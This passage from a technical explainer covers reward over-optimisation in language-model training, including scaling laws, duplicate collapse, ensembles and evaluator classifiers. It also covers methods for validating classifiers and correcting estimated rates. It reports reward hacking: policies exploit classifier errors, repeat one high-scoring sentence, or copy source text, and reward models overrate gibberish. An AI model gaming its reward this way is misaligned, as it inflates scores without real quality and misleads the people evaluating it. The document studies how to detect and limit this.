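Errors less extreme than the one on the jumble also matter. We can model a text's score as its quality plus an error, where the two are independent and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The errors cancel out over many ordinary outputs, but a text with an unusually high score probably has both good quality and an error that raised its score.

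The score has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 16 texts therefore has an average score of 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal distributions. The share of the gain in score that is real equals

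Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Under these assumptions, harder selection always improves quality, though by less than it raises the score. Quality can fall only if the assumptions fail, for example if some errors are far larger than a normal distribution would produce, or if errors grow as the texts become less like the classifier's training data.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original model follows from n alone. Rank all possible outputs by score from 0 to 1. Selection makes a text at rank u more probable by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected texts gives

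KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

At n = 16, the KL divergence is 1.84 nats (the unit when the logarithms are natural). It grows slowly, reaching 5.91 nats at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000. The formula assumes that no two texts get the same score. If many scores round to the same value, selection is weaker and the real divergence is smaller.

### How quality rises and then falls

Measuring quality at many levels of optimisation takes an enormous number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

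With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the useful part of the optimisation. For best-of-n, it is the initial slope, and random errors in the proxy reduce it. The constant β (unrelated to the KL weight of the same name) describes how quickly the gain shrinks as the policy moves away from the texts the proxy was trained on. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

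The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

The table shows the best-of-n curve for α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

| Candidates (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
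|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy's score would keep rising down the whole table, so a researcher who looked only at that score would have no reason to stop at 147.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. Larger proxies and more training data made over-optimisation milder. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergences aren't comparable between the two methods.

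The gold score was itself a model's output, so the falling curves show that the scores of a small reward model and a large one diverge, but not that people would like the texts less. If both models overrate the same texts, the curves understate the damage. The proxies were also trained on the policy's own responses, an advantage that off-the-shelf classifiers lack. A classifier trained on film reviews might become a misleading reward sooner, and the fitted constants wouldn't apply to it.

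### Later tests

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) looked for the same effect in DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold standard. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

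Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they selected among up to 8,192 responses. The best gold score across all numbers of responses grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Raising M from 600 to 300,000 increases √(ln M) only from 2.53 to 3.55, so the gains from additional data shrink quickly.

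For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and ln M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which is right. √M explained only 80.3%. The results for the larger proxies favoured √(ln M).

Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain in quality:

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, that happens at 6.4 nats.

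The derivation treats the quality of each response as independent, so a label on one text gives no information about another. Real classifiers generalise across texts, so the limit for a sentiment model can't be calculated from the number of reviews it was trained on. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing responses; they didn't train a policy or use human ratings.

More recent reward models still have large errors that optimisation can exploit. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* that leading reward models can score optimised gibberish above meaningful reference answers.

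A language model that grades text against written criteria can have the same weakness. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write fiction using a reward based on a fixed list of criteria. The reward rose almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that beat the original model's in a separate evaluation did not consistently improve.

### When people judged the texts

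Ziegler and colleagues compared their GPT-2 model trained to raise the Amazon-review classifier's score with one whose reward model had learned from 5,000 human choices. For each of 1,024 book excerpts, three raters picked the more "positive and happy" continuation. The majority preferred the model trained on human choices for 77% of the excerpts.

This result shows that the classifier's score was the worse target, but not why. The classifier had learned what satisfied customers write about products, which differs from a happy turn in a novel. A policy could raise that score without exploiting any error, and raters might still not like the text. The winning model also had an advantage because its training labels came from the same labelling company, under the same instructions, as the final ratings. Ziegler and colleagues themselves call this kind of evaluation "perilous". They report no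 comparison between the classifier-trained model and the original GPT-2, so training with the classifier reward may still have been better than no reward training.

In the Quark experiment, raters found the classifier-trained model's text more positive than the original model's. The two results are compatible because a classifier reward can produce a real improvement even if a reward based on human choices works better.

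Human choices also contain errors that a policy can exploit. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a summariser on 60,000 labels, it learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copies made up 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. They also preferred a baseline that copied the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and they suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying because it was quick.

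### One sentence, thousands of times

A classifier scores each text separately, so a policy gets full reward for writing the same high-scoring text every time. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) show how repetitive a policy can become. They used a ready-made classifier, a single linear layer on top of GPT-2, and gave a text a reward of 1 if the classifier labelled it "very positive" and 0 otherwise. They drew 10,000 texts from each trained policy and counted the duplicates.

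| Training method | Example of the output | Copies in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance" | 1 |
| Reward with a KL penalty | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 4,418 |
| Reward with a KL penalty | A line that urges readers to be "the first to know" | 3,560 |
| Reward multiplied by the text's original probability | The same thank-you for supporting journalism | 10,000 |
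| Khalifa and colleagues' method | "This book is incredibly rich, entertaining, and extremely enjoyable" | 1 |

Two sentences made up 80% of the output of the policy trained with the KL penalty. Both look like subscription appeals from a local newspaper's website. A reader might call them polite but probably not "very positive", so the policy had found texts that the classifier overrates and wrote little else. The average score doesn't show this because every copy counts as a success.

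In theory, a KL penalty shouldn't lead to such repetition, because the ideal policy keeps the original model's relative probabilities for equally rewarded texts. Khalifa and colleagues' own method has nearly the same target, the original model's distribution restricted to texts with the right label. It trains the policy to match that distribution instead of maximising a reward, and its examples each appear only once. The repetition therefore probably comes from how reinforcement learning searches for the ideal policy. Training reinforces a rewarded text each time the policy writes it, so a text that is slightly too common can become even more common.

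Different measures of variety detect different failures. The policy trained on the reward alone rarely produced the same text twice, but it repeated words within a text, which a count of distinct words per text would reveal. The thank-you sentence would pass that test, so a researcher has to compare outputs with one another to detect it, for instance by counting exact duplicates or shared word sequences across the sample.

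*ZYN* (Gallego, 2023) describes a collapse with a different cause. Gallego used Flan-T5, a language model trained to follow instructions, as a ready-made classifier by asking it "Is this movie review positive?" When the reward was the logit for "Yes" alone, training also raised the logit for "No", and the policy soon collapsed. He then changed the reward to the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

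### KL penalties and early stopping

Ziegler and colleagues used a KL penalty to keep the texts coherent, varied and within the range where the reward was valid. When Khalifa and colleagues trained without a penalty, their models repeated words.

Gao and colleagues found less benefit from a penalty. It raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, by limiting how far the policy moved. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

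A limit on KL divergence doesn't guarantee variety. A policy that always answers a prompt with the same text has a divergence of ln(1/p), where p is the original model's probability of writing that text. If the original model would write it once in 22,000 attempts, the divergence is 10 nats, the level Ziegler and colleagues set for their sentiment models trained on human choices. A tighter limit allows less repetition but also restricts useful changes. Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021), in *Attribute Alignment*, raise the second problem as an objection to a KL term in their own method for controlling sentiment and topic.

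Early stopping needs a measure of quality from outside the training loop, because the peak can't be detected from the reward. If Gao and colleagues' curves hold, though, the timing doesn't have to be exact. Overshooting the best d by 25%, or 56% in terms of KL divergence, loses 6% of the maximum gain on the best-of-n curve and 3% on the reinforcement-learning curve. Human ratings at a few points during training could be enough to find the peak that precisely. A sudden collapse into one sentence wouldn't follow a smooth curve, so researchers would also need to check for duplicates much more often than they collect ratings.

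### Changing the target during training

Researchers who train their own reward model can retrain it on the policy's latest outputs, including texts it has begun to overrate. Gao and colleagues calculated that, in reinforcement learning, covering the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the stages' distances add up to d. Because the extra term contains β but not α, retraining helps with errors on unfamiliar text and not with ordinary noise.

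In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, updating the reward model with fresh outputs throughout training helped with summaries but not with sentiment. Raters preferred the resulting model about 65% of the time for summaries and exactly 50% of the time for sentiment. The sentiment models had needed very little human data, and people were already judging texts close to those the policy would write.

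Motwani and colleagues instead added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half of the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model compared stories in pairs. The policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. It beat the original model in 73.9% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, against 57.5% for a policy trained with a fixed list of criteria. Human readers preferred it to the original in 70.5% of cases. The method changed both the criteria and the form of the comparison, so the overall gain doesn't show how much each change contributed.

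An off-the-shelf classifier stays fixed by definition. A researcher could alternate between several, but this would help only if the classifiers overrated different texts.

### Fluency terms

Adding a fluency score to the reward may prevent repetitive output such as "performance performance performance". Gallego added the question "Is this text too repetitive?", scored so that "no" raised the reward, and gave it the same weight as the question about sentiment. His policies learned to write positive reviews, but he doesn't report a run without the repetition question, so its contribution is unclear.

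In one version of their experiment, Khalifa and colleagues multiplied the classifier's reward by the original model's probability of the text, so that only fluent text would score highly. All 10,000 samples were then the same fluent sentence. A single text has the highest product, and a policy that maximises the product should write that text every time.

Fluency terms can therefore remove broken sentences while making the output even more uniform. An acceptability classifier trained on CoLA would also fail to penalize this repetition, because the thank-you sentence is grammatical however often the policy writes it. Such a classifier also adds its own errors, which training can exploit. With harmonic or weighted averages, the researcher has to choose how much fluency can make up for weak sentiment, and a text may score well without being good on either measure. In a test where Gallego rewarded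 reviews that "sound professional", one output claimed that a film had "quite a deal of skill development" and received a score of 0.96.

### Ensembles and a second classifier

An ensemble combines several classifiers, usually by averaging their scores or taking the lowest. If each one overrates different texts, a text can get an undeservedly high combined score only when several classifiers make unrelated errors in its favour. According to Aouad and colleagues' review, earlier studies found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom the review cites, conclude in their subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

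Researchers can also reserve a second classifier for evaluation. The policy never trains on this classifier's scores, so exploiting an error specific to the reward classifier shouldn't raise them. If the reward score rises and the evaluation score doesn't, that is a clear warning that the policy may be exploiting such errors.

How well both remedies work depends on how strongly the classifiers' errors correlate. The table uses the earlier model, in which quality and error have equal variance and the researcher keeps the best of 16 texts. With one classifier as the reward, its score rises by 2.50 and quality rises by 1.25.

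| Correlation between errors | Gain in quality when the reward averages four classifiers | Gain shown by a separate evaluator when one classifier is the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.58 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.87 |
| 0.8 | 1.30 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.50 |

If the errors are independent, the evaluator's score rises by 1.25, which is the true gain. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises by 2.25, so four-fifths of the inflation goes undetected. At that correlation, the ensemble is also barely better than a single classifier.

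Sentiment classifiers are likely to correlate highly with one another because developers often train them on similar reviews with similar labels, so they learn the same shortcuts. If sarcastic praise is rare in those reviews, all the classifiers have few examples to learn from. Many also start from related encoders that were pretrained on similar text. Using a different architecture changes some errors, but it can't make up for examples missing from the training data.

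In tests by Zhao and colleagues, neither SiEBERT nor the SST-2 DistilBERT model ever classified "a perfect little atrocity" as negative, although the two models differ in size and in the variety of their training data. If a policy trained on DistilBERT's score began to write such phrases, SiEBERT would also score them as positive, and the training would appear to have worked. An evaluator that makes different errors would have to be trained on other kinds of text, with labels collected in another way.

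Agreement between two classifiers doesn't prove that the text improved, because both may make the same error. Gallego used a separate fine-tuned sentiment classifier as the "ground truth" for his GPT-2 policy, and its average score for continuations of 64 review openings rose from 0.59 to 0.99. The rise is good evidence that the policy did more than exploit a quirk of Flan-T5. But the policy could also have scored 0.99 by finding stock praise that both models overrate.

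## Checking a classifier and correcting its estimates

A claim about what readers would think of generated text needs labels from readers. A few hundred labels are often enough to estimate how frequently a classifier errs on each system's outputs and to correct the rates it reports.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much of two language models' output is toxic, and a classifier has already scored 10,000 outputs from each. Two figures describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of harmless texts that it leaves unflagged. To estimate them, the researcher can:

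1. Run both systems on the same prompts and sample outputs from each.
2. Split each system's outputs into score ranges and label a larger fraction of the rare ranges.
3. Have at least three people label each text without knowing which system wrote it or how it scored, and keep their individual labels.
4. Weight each labelled text by the number of outputs it represents.
5. Calculate the results separately for each system.

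The second step matters most when toxic text is rare. If 5% of a system's outputs are toxic, 200 random outputs contain only about 10 toxic ones. A sensitivity of 0.8 estimated from those 10 has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.13.

The table shows a possible sample from one system, with two score ranges for simplicity.

| Score | Outputs | Labelled | Toxic | Harmless | Outputs per label |
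|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or higher (flagged) | 1,250 | 100 | 64 | 36 | 12.5 |
| Below 0.5 | 8,750 | 175 | 4 | 171 | 50 |

Without weights, sensitivity appears to be 64/68, or 0.94, and specificity 171/207, or 0.83. With weights, the sample represents 800 toxic outputs that the classifier flagged and 200 that it missed, so sensitivity is 0.80. Specificity is 8,550/9,000, or 0.95.

The weighted labels also estimate the toxic rate directly, at 10% (1,000 of 10,000 outputs). The standard error is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for 275 labels from a simple random sample. The drawback is the large weight on each low-scoring text. If the raters had found six toxic texts in the lower range instead of four, the estimated sensitivity would have been 0.73.

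To check calibration, the researcher compares the average score in each score range with the weighted share of toxic texts in that range. Measuring pair accuracy requires a separate sample of pairs, each with two outputs from one system for the same prompt. People choose the more toxic output in each pair, and the researcher counts how often the classifier also scores that output as more toxic.

### Separate figures for each system

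Suppose 10% of System A's outputs and 5% of System B's are toxic, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 on both. It flags 80% of the toxic texts and 5% of the harmless ones:

- System A: 0.80 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5%
- System B: 0.80 × 5% + 0.05 × 95% = 8.75%

Both rates are too high, but the systems are in the right order. If specificity on System B is only 0.90, the classifier flags 0.80 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 13.5% of its outputs. System B now looks worse than System A, although it is half as toxic. Such a small difference in specificity is plausible, given how often Welbl and colleagues' false positives contained identity terms. Pooling the labels from both systems would give a single specificity of about 0.92 and hide the cause of the reversal.

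A classifier's errors can differ between systems, as they did for Mistral's stories in Rohrbacher and colleagues' study. But in the 150 GPT 4.1 sentences, the classifiers mistook a sentence with no setting for an atmospheric one only four times, so such errors can't explain why GPT 4.1's stories seemed so much more atmospheric than human fiction.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, did a similar check on a language model judge. GPT-5 scored work that people had produced with GPT and Claude models, and human raters scored a sample of the same work. GPT-5's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.48 for work produced with Claude models, but only 0.18 for work produced with GPT models. GPT-5 also overrated the GPT work by 0.33 points on a five-point scale and the Claude work by 0.15, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

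### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the researcher knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The method, known as the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from epidemiology, where it corrects for imperfect medical tests. Recent work applies it to language models that act as judges, and it works for any classifier that gives yes-or-no labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the formula for the flagged share. Let θ be the true rate and q the share of texts that the classifier flags. Then

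q = sensitivity · θ + (1 − specificity)(1 − θ).

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

q = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · θ,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For System A, this is (0.125 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075/0.75, or 10%. For System B, where specificity is 0.90, it is 0.035/0.70, or 5%. Both estimates match the true rates.

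Measuring the classifier's errors on one system and reusing the figures for the others saves labels, but it can make a comparison between systems less accurate. Applying System A's figures to System B gives 0.085/0.75, or 11.3%. System B then appears to be 1.3 points worse than System A, a larger mistake than the uncorrected gap of 1.0 point.

Fiedler (2026) shows why in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags toxic and harmless texts equally often. This division multiplies any error in the borrowed figures by 1/J. In one of his simulations, J was 0.3 for one system and 0.6 for the other, and the correction with shared figures was further from the truth than the uncorrected comparison.

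Fiedler found the same problem in real data. Two language models answered multiple-choice biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, judged the answers. J was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. One biology comparison that used shared figures for both models favoured the less accurate one with high confidence.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between systems, with confidence intervals. He warns that using the same sensitivity and specificity for all systems may still be wrong even if the interval for the difference includes zero. For example, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has the same J (0.75) as one with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, but the second wrongly flags twice as many harmless texts.

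The correction also adds random error, because the researcher estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of labels. With 200 random labels from System A, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.3 points, while the uncorrected rate was off by 2.5, so the correction barely helps. It can also produce impossible values. If a classifier with a specificity of 0.95 flags only 4% of a system's outputs, the corrected rate is negative.

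*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate and an adaptive way to allocate labels that shortens the interval. Fiedler instead uses the bootstrap, resampling the labelled and unlabelled texts many times, repeating the whole calculation each time and measuring how much the result varies.

### The prediction-powered estimator

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. It starts with the classifier's average over all the outputs, then adds the average difference between the human label and the classifier's label on a random labelled sample:

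estimate = mean(classifier, all outputs) + mean(human − classifier, labelled outputs).

Suppose the researcher labels 200 random outputs from each system, and each sample happens to match the true rates exactly. For System A, the classifier misses 4 toxic texts and wrongly flags 9 harmless ones. The average difference is (4 − 9)/200, or −2.5 points, and the estimate is 12.5 − 2.5 = 10%. For System B, it misses 2 and wrongly flags 19. The average difference is −8.5 points, so the estimate is 13.5 − 8.5 = 5%.

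The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the classifier is. If the classifier flags a share q of the outputs and the true rate is θ, the expected difference between the human labels and the classifier's is θ − q, and adding q gives θ. A useless classifier that flagged everything would have an average of 1, and the correction would reduce it to the average of the human labels. This argument requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the same outputs, or to be weighted to correct for oversampling.

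An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The method saves labels only if the differences between human and classifier labels vary less than the human labels themselves. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the classifier's contribution by a weight λ:

estimate = mean(human, labelled) + λ · [mean(classifier, all) − mean(classifier, labelled)].

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimator, and setting λ = 0 ignores the classifier. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes random error. The table compares the methods for 200 randomly sampled human labels and 10,000 classifier labels per system, with a classifier specificity of 0.95 on System A and 0.90 on System B. "Worth" is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a classifier.

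| Method | System A, standard error | Worth | System B, standard error | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.1 points | 200 | 1.5 points | 200 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.3 points | 166 | 3.1 points | 49 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.8 points | 270 | 2.2 points | 95 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.6 points | 366 | 1.4 points | 249 |

For System B, the original prediction-powered estimator wastes more than half of the human labels, because the classifier's many false alarms add more variation than its correct predictions remove. The best λ for this system is about 0.28, so most of the information comes from the human labels. In a real study, the researcher has to estimate λ, so the gains would be slightly smaller.

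*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a related estimator. It replaces each classifier output with the average human label for texts with that output, then adds the average remaining difference. Fiedler notes that, for yes-or-no labels, the estimator becomes equivalent to PPI++ as the samples grow.

### Testing whether a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a hypothesis test for this that uses an imperfect judge. The test starts from the assumption that the true failure rate is at least the limit, α, and certifies the system only if the data make that unlikely. It has four steps:

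1. Estimate sensitivity and the false-positive rate, f = 1 − specificity, on a small human-labelled sample.
2. Convert the limit into the rate the judge would report for a system exactly at the limit: α′ = f + (sensitivity − f) · α.
3. Subtract a safety margin to get the threshold. For a 5% risk of false certification, the margin is 1.645 times the square root of α′(1 − α′)/n + α² · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/n₁ + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/n₀. Here n is the number of judge-labelled texts, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and non-failures in the human-labelled sample.
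4. Certify the system if the judge's reported rate is below the threshold.

Suppose the limit for System B is 10%, and the researcher has 200 random human labels and 10,000 classifier labels. If specificity is 0.95, α′ is 12.5% and the threshold is 9.3%. The classifier's rate is 8.75%, so System B passes. If specificity is 0.90, the threshold is 13.1% and the classifier's rate is 13.5%, so System B fails, although its true rate is still 5%. A test on the 200 human labels alone would have a threshold of about 6.5%, and System B would pass with an observed rate of 5%.

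Feng and colleagues also derive the condition under which their test detects acceptable systems more reliably than human labels alone:

(sensitivity − f)² > [α² · sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/θ + (1 − α)² · f(1 − f)/(1 − θ)] / [θ(1 − θ)].

With α = 0.10, θ = 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.80, even perfect specificity would not satisfy this condition. When failures are rare, the labelled sample contains too few of them to estimate sensitivity well, and thousands of extra classifier labels can't make up for that.

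The test assumes that both sets of texts are independent random samples from the same population, that sensitivity is higher than the false-positive rate, and that the human labels are correct. It also assumes that the judge's errors on different texts are independent once the true labels are known. Including several outputs for the same prompt could break this assumption, because the same word may mislead the judge each time. Feng and colleagues say the 5% limit on false certifications is guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem allows the rate to exceed 5% by an amount that shrinks as the samples grow.

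In the toxicity experiments, two small language models labelled online comments and tweets, and a wrong label counted as a failure. A larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each label was right. Feng and colleagues repeated the test 1,000 times with new samples and report that it kept the rate of false certifications to the 5% target on both datasets. With capable judges, the test failed to certify a good enough system far less often than a test using only human labels, but prediction-powered tests often did better when the judges were poor.

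Whether a classifier passes the test can depend heavily on the labelled sample. One tweet classifier was certified even though its true error rate was 41%, above the limit of 30%. In the labelled sample of 25 tweets, the judge had wrongly objected to 9 of the classifier's 17 correct labels. This raised α′ to 67%, and the classifier passed because the judge objected to only 45% of labels in the larger set. With another sample of 25 from the same dataset, the judge objected to none of the 22 correct labels, and the classifier failed, as it should have.

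Limiting the estimates of sensitivity and specificity to a plausible range reduced missed certifications, especially with fewer than 50 labels. But if the true values lie outside the range, the test may certify bad systems too often. Basing the range on the accuracy reported in an off-the-shelf classifier's model card would be risky, because that accuracy was measured on other text.

### When two scores count as a tie

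For best-of-n selection and preference pairs, the researcher needs to know how large a score difference must be before people would notice a difference between the texts. The score difference should be measured in log-odds, because a margin of 0.05 in probability would count any two texts scoring above 0.95 as tied.

To estimate the margin, the researcher has people compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt and groups the pairs by score difference. Suppose three people compare each of 400 pairs and the majority decides. The results might look like this:

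| Difference in log-odds | Pairs | People preferred the higher-scoring text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 160 | 84 (53%) |
| 1 to 2 | 110 | 65 (59%) |
| 2 to 3 | 70 | 49 (70%) |
| 3 to 4 | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Over 4 | 20 | 18 (90%) |

Accuracy is 62% when every pair is used. A margin of 2 leaves 130 pairs and raises accuracy to 76%, but the classifier is right on only about 70% of the pairs just above that margin. A researcher who wants at least 75% accuracy at every remaining difference therefore needs a margin of about 3, which leaves only 60 pairs.

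A fitted curve makes better use of small groups. It can model the chance that people prefer the higher-scoring text as σ(a · d), where σ is the sigmoid function and d is the difference. That chance reaches a target t at d = ln[t/(1 − t)]/a. An a of 0.36 roughly fits the table and gives a margin of 3.1 for t = 0.75. Two texts with positive probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 differ by 2.3, so they fall below that margin and would count as a tie.

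The researcher can then drop tied pairs before DPO training. In best-of-n selection, the researcher can use another criterion or a coin flip to choose among the texts within the margin of the top score. The researcher should choose the margin on one set of pairs and report accuracy on another, because the margin that looks best in one sample does so partly by luck. Feng and colleagues make the same point about choosing a judge. A margin so large that almost no pairs remain suggests that the classifier can't rank this generator's outputs.

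### What temperature scaling can repair

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant T, which the researcher chooses to minimise the cross-entropy loss on human-labelled texts. Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of 0.98 but is right only 90% of the time. The log-odds of 0.98 and 0.90 are 3.89 and 2.20, so T = 1.77 reduces the confidence to 0.90.

This makes average probabilities more accurate, and it can correct the scale of log-odds before a researcher turns them into preference probabilities. It doesn't change labels or rankings, so pair accuracy stays the same, as do sensitivity and specificity at a threshold of 0.5. The tie margin shrinks by a factor of T along with the scores, so the same pairs remain tied.

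One temperature can't calibrate a classifier on two systems where its error rates differ. If the classifier is right 90% of the time on System A and 98% on System B, a temperature of T = 1.77 that calibrates it on System A makes it underconfident on System B. A temperature also can't correct a constant bias towards one class. That requires adding an offset to the log-odds, which can change labels, unlike a temperature, but also leaves the order of texts unchanged.

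Temperature scaling also does little for a log-odds reward. Dividing the reward by T has the same effect on the ideal policy as multiplying the KL weight β by T, so the researcher could change β instead. Standard GRPO normalises rewards, so the scaling has practically no effect there.

### Repeating the validation during training

Training favours texts that the classifier overrates, so sensitivity and specificity measured before training may not hold for later outputs. For the same reason, the labelled sample in best-of-n selection should consist of the selected texts.

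A researcher can save the policy at several points in training, generate outputs for the same prompts at each point, and label a random sample of them. Raters shouldn't know which stage a text comes from. Mixing texts from all stages into each batch keeps a gradual change in the raters' standards from looking like a change in the policy. The prediction-powered estimator then gives a corrected rate for each stage, as in this invented example:

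| Stage of training | Classifier: positive | Human minus classifier | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | −1 point | 59% |
| Early | 80% | −3 points | 77% |
| Middle | 92% | −8 points | 84% |
| Late | 98% | −21 points | 77% |

The classifier's rate rises throughout, but the corrected rate peaks in the middle. If the researcher labelled 200 texts per stage and every disagreement was a text the classifier overrated, the seven-point fall at the end would have a standard error of about 3.5 points. The fall would then be about two standard errors, just enough to suggest a real decline. Halving the standard error would take four times as many labels.

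The Rogan–Gladen formula can sometimes reveal, without new labels, that a classifier's sensitivity or specificity figures are outdated. Suppose sensitivity was 0.95 and specificity 0.90 before training, and the classifier labels 98% of outputs positive late in training. The corrected rate is then 103.5%, which is impossible, so at least one of the old figures probably no longer applies. A plausible corrected rate doesn't show that the old figures still hold.

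If the researcher uses the human labels to choose the best stage, they need a fresh set of labels to measure the final result, because the chosen stage may have scored highest partly by chance.

### When people disagree about the labels

All these methods treat the human label as correct, but sometimes people can't agree on one. Morabito and colleagues told 162 people either the truth about how strong their language model was, or that it was stronger or weaker than it really was. A classifier, Claude Haiku 4.5 with written instructions, then labelled each message they wrote as "collaborative" or "directive". When the task was to invent funny acronyms, people who thought their model was weaker than it was sent more collaborative messages. Although people wrote these messages and the classifier was a prompted language model, validating it raises the same problems as validating a classifier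 of generated text.

Three annotators labelled 100 of the messages. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.506. The classifier's kappa with their majority label was lower:

| Task | Messages | Kappa, classifier and majority |
|---|---|---|
| Describing an image | 34 | 0.199 |
| Writing to an employer | 32 | 0.395 |
| Inventing acronyms | 34 | 0.217 |
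| All tasks | 100 | 0.269 |

By a common convention, kappa values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement and those from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair". The sample was balanced between the classifier's two labels, so chance agreement was about 50%. A kappa of 0.217 therefore means the classifier matched the majority on roughly 61% of the acronym messages. With 34 messages, the 95% confidence interval for that kappa runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the classifier may have done no better than chance.

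Human disagreement explains only part of this. Suppose each message has a correct label, the two labels are equally common, and the annotators make independent mistakes. A kappa of 0.506 then implies that each annotator is right about 86% of the time and the majority about 94%. A perfect classifier would still reach a kappa of about 0.89 against that majority. But if the distinction itself is unclear, many messages have no correct label, and sensitivity and specificity only measure agreement with these three annotators.

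The classifier's errors may have differed between groups, because people who underestimated their model wrote longer acronym messages, and a classifier may make different errors on long and short texts. This weakens Morabito and colleagues' argument that the errors can't have created the difference between groups and can only make a real difference look smaller. They infer that the errors are equally distributed because the classifier wasn't given information about what each person had been told.

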